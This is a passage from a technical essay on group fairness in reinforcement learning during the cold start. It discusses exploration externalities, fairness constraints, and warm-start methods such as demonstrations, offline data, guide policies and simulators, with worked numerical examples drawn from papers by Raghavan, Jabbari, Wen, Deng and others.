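Adding patients from another group can do harm early in learning, although it never does in the long-run theory. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) show this early harm in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, using an imaginary navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges.

| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Bridges they can reach |
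|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | Top only |
| Minority, no choice | 4.75% | Bottom only |
| Minority, with a choice | 0.25% | Both |

The service uses an optimistic algorithm, which favours whichever bridge it has less data on. The majority supplies a lot of data on the top bridge, so the algorithm sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If the service had only minority drivers, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, and the algorithm would send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is slightly better, but helps them when the bottom bridge is better.

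With T drivers and a difference of 1/√T between the bridges, the minority's regret grows as √T in the bad case and stays constant in the good one. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the evidence is never enough to tell such similar bridges apart reliably.

The possible loss is small. Among a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice, and each loses 0.001 points by choosing wrongly, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 points in total. The example proves that more data can hurt a group, but not that the harm is large in practice.

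Baek and Farias answer that the harm disappears if the difference between the bridges stays fixed while the number of drivers grows. They accept that the majority can hurt the minority in the early steps. Their long-run measure leaves out those steps, which are the ones that matter for a cold start.

Raghavan and colleagues also found that the problem almost vanishes if people's circumstances vary enough at random. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the best current estimate, then learns what it needs without deliberate exploration. They prove that the minority's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority. The result assumes that rewards are a linear function of the recorded features and that every feature has some random variation. A greedy agent can still go badly wrong outside these conditions, for instance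 if it starts from records with a missing variable.

### What fairness costs while the agent learns

The fairness rule against favouring a worse action does not lower the reward achievable after learning, because some optimal policy always satisfies it. However, Jabbari and colleagues show that the loss of reward during learning can be very large.

Their example is a row of n states. In each state, one action moves the agent a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good and the agent must never favour any of them. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose at random until then.

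With 20 states, the agent must move right 19 times in a row. Moving at random, it needs 1,048,574 steps on average to do this, or about 120 years at one decision an hour. With k actions, the number of steps is of order kⁿ. An agent without the fairness rule could keep moving right and arrive after 19 steps. Only the fairness rule makes this task hard, since an ordinary algorithm learns it quickly, whereas no algorithm could do better than guessing on the keypad.

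Allowing a slight preference for worse actions lowers the bound, but it still grows exponentially with the number of states. If the probability of a worse action may exceed that of a better one by up to 0.1, the bound for 20 states and two actions falls from about a million steps to about 27,000.

Jabbari and colleagues get further by ignoring small differences in value. In this relaxed version, the agent must not favour an action whose long-term value is lower by more than a margin α. Their algorithm, Fair-E³, works as follows:

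1. In a state with too little data, it acts completely at random for a fixed number of steps and records the results.
2. In a state with enough data, it discards every action that looks more than about α worse than the best.
3. Using only the remaining actions, it either heads for unfamiliar states or collects reward.

The time that Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and they prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. An hourly heating agent with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps, which with two actions gives a factor of 2²⁰, again about a million. With γ = 0.99 the factor is about 10³⁰. With constants set to 1, the full guarantee for 20 states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and margins of 0.1 requires more than 10³⁵ steps. Jabbari and colleagues didn't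 try to make the algorithm efficient, but tuning cannot remove the exponential term.

The rule also clashes with most of the remedies for the cold start. Acting at random satisfies it perfectly, but a warm start is meant to avoid random action. Optimistic algorithms often break the rule because they favour uncertain actions before there is evidence that those actions are better. A firm could, without much harm, choose at random among applicants who meet its minimum standard. Random choice is intolerable for drug doses, but there the actions are treatments, so the rule has little to do with fairness to patients.

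### Starting from a policy known to be fair

Parity between groups is easier to satisfy from the first day. If a person's outcome depends only on the decision, as when the outcome is simply whether the bank offers a loan, then a policy that gives everyone the same chance of each decision is fair whatever else is true. Wen and colleagues use the best policy of this kind as a starting point when the bank doesn't yet know how its decisions affect applicants:

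1. Run the cautious fair policy for a set number of episodes and record what happens.
2. Estimate from the records how each decision changes an applicant's state.
3. Find the most profitable policy in the estimated model that keeps the gap between the groups within half the permitted tolerance.
4. Use that policy from then on, without further learning.

Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between groups stays within the full tolerance in every episode, including those spent learning. The guarantee assumes that the cautious policy tries every action in every state. With 10 states, two actions, five decisions per applicant, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires a learning period of at least 115 billion applicants. They call their approach naive and leave better ones to future work.

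Their simulation uses credit-score data for white borrowers and for a combined group of Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It compares finished policies and does not test the learning period, but it gives an idea of what a fair start would cost the bank.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit, ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Fair if decisions had no effect on applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
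| Fair, allows for the effect of decisions | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The cautious policy in the last row reduces the bank's reward by about 4%, which seems a modest loss for fairness during learning. However, the measure counts any loan as a good outcome, even one that the borrower can't repay. A hospital that gave every patient the same chance of each treatment, regardless of diagnosis, would be equally fair by this measure, but it would be dangerous.

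Parity over a whole episode also allows a policy to refuse one group early and make up for it later. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022, *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*) require parity at every step. Their algorithm estimates separately for each group how decisions change people's circumstances. It then looks for the most profitable policy that keeps the estimated gap between groups within an allowance at each step, and shrinks the allowance as data accumulate.

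The permitted gap is large at first because the estimates are poor, so the constraint is weakest during the cold start. The guarantee begins only after a threshold number of episodes. The paper's simulation has eight steps, ten states and two actions. With those values and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the threshold is about 110,000 episodes if each episode includes one person from each group, and about 110 if each includes ten. Both figures are calculated with the constants set to 1. Even after 262,144 episodes, the length of the simulation, the formula allows a gap of 97 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Halving the permitted gap takes about eight times as many episodes.

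The simulated agent did much better than its guarantee. On credit-score data for white and Black borrowers, it had a smaller gap between the groups at the same reward than an agent without a fairness condition or one with a simple penalty for unfairness. The gap stabilized during training. The theory assumes that any state can follow any action, so, like the theory of conservative exploration without resets, it does not cover permanent harm.

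### What each warm start would need

The survey by Reuel and Ma describes no study that combines a fairness condition with demonstrations, a guide policy or offline-to-online learning, though researchers may have tried this since 2024. The conditions each remedy must meet to stay fair are therefore mostly inferred from the definitions and theorems. Numbers in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named study.

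**Demonstrations.** An agent that copies an expert also copies the expert's treatment of each group. If a bank's loan officers accepted 60% of one group and 40% of another with the same finances, an agent that copied them perfectly would start with a gap of 20 percentage points. For the warm start to be fair, the expert's own decisions would have to meet the fairness condition, and the demonstrations would have to include enough people from every group. In a set of 200 demonstrations, a group that makes up 5% of the population appears about ten times, which is too few to learn how its needs differ. The experiments with demonstrations on mazes, grasping and folding did not involve groups of people, so they did not test either requirement.

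The rule against favouring a worse action is harder to reconcile with copying an expert. The expert's habit doesn't prove that the preferred action is better, so an agent that follows it may break the rule from its first decision.

Offline data is often thinnest for the people whom earlier decision-makers served least. Wen and colleagues give the example of minorities who have received fewer loans, so the bank has less evidence that they repay. A policy trained on this data may wrongly rate these applicants as risky and keep refusing them.

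The formula that Huang and colleagues proved for hybrid learning, where C measures how poorly the records cover the alternatives, illustrates the effect. Suppose an agent learns separately about two groups, with 9,000 new patients from the majority and 1,000 from the minority. The hospital has 27,000 records of majority patients and 3,000 of minority patients.

| Points lost per 1,000 patients | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
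|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 10.5 | 31.6 | 3.0 |
| Records cover both groups well (C = 1) | 5.3 | 15.8 | 3.0 |
| Records cover the minority poorly (C = 10) | 5.3 | 27.7 | 5.3 |

A warm start from good records halves both groups' losses, but the minority still loses three times as much as the majority. When the minority's records are poor, the warm start still helps both groups, but the minority loses more than five times as much. A study that reported only the average loss would show a clear success. Sharing data between the groups would narrow the gap if they respond to treatment in similar ways, but could mislead the agent about the minority if they don't.

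Some research addresses fair learning from records alone. Reuel and Ma single out a 2019 method by Metevier and colleagues for offline contextual bandits, which accepts several definitions of fairness but is limited to tasks with a single decision per person. A fairness guarantee for an offline policy also doesn't extend to the online learning that follows, when pretrained agents often get worse. An average drop of 13 points could mean that both groups lost 13 points, or that one lost nothing and the other lost far more. The experiments on unlearning used simulated robots, so they can't show how losses are split between groups of people.

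**Guide policies.** The cautious policy of Wen and colleagues acts as a guide policy, though they don't call it one, because it makes the decisions while the agent gathers data. Their proof is the strongest evidence that a guide can keep the learning process fair, but it covers an abrupt switch from the guide to a finished policy. It doesn't extend to Jump-Start and related methods, which gradually hand control to a learner that is still improving.

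A gradual handover could satisfy demographic parity if the designer limits the learner's share of episodes. Suppose the guide treats both groups equally and the learner takes over a random 5% of episodes, each in full. Even if the learner helped everyone in one group and no one in the other, the overall gap would be 5 percentage points. The agent could raise the learner's share as evidence of the learner's fairness accumulates. Choosing episodes at random spreads the risk evenly, but the people in those episodes still face an untrained policy.

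The usual test for handing over control would also have to change. If the learner succeeds with 95% of the majority and 20% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, its average success rate is 91%. An algorithm that uses only the average would hand over control. A fair version would have to check each group's results separately, and the smallest group would determine when the handover happens.

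Baseline constraints usually cap a conservative agent's total loss across everyone. With a 10% cap, a clinic can give one patient in ten a treatment that does nothing. If one patient in ten belongs to a minority, the agent could run every experiment on those patients. After 1,000 patients it would still have met the constraint, and all 100 minority patients would have received a useless treatment.

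Baek and Farias's result suggests that this could happen in practice, because an agent that minimises total regret tends to explore in the group where exploring adds the least regret. A separate budget for each group would prevent this. In the example, the minority could then have at most ten such experiments per 100 patients, the same rate as everyone else. However, such a budget only protects each group relative to its existing level of care. If the standard treatment earns 10 points for the majority and 8 for the minority, an agent that loses 10% in both groups leaves them at 9 and 7.2.

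Safe policy improvement has the same weakness, and a similar remedy is to approve a new policy only if it passes the test in every group. Suppose a treatment policy raises the success rate from 70% to 75% in both groups. A team needs results from about 200 patients in a group to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate there is above 70%. If the minority makes up 5% of patients, the team needs about 4,000 patients in all. The majority would therefore wait much longer for the better policy than it would under a test of the average.

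**Simulators.** When an agent trains in a simulator, no one bears the burden of exploration. Baek and Farias make the related point that the conflict between groups exists only because the agent doesn't know the values of its options. The benefit depends on the simulator being about equally accurate for every group. An agent trained in a simulator built mostly from the majority's data may be well prepared for the majority but still have a cold start with everyone else.

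A policy can be fair in a simplified simulator and unfair in a more realistic one. In the loan simulation of Wen and colleagues, one fair policy came from a model in which decisions have no effect on applicants. In the full simulation, where a refusal makes later loans harder to repay, this policy produced a gap between groups of 0.14, above the permitted 0.10. Under equality of opportunity, ignoring the effect of decisions mattered less, with a gap of 0.11. Wen and colleagues chose by hand how much a refusal hurts an applicant, and they point out that estimating such effects would require data that track changes over time.
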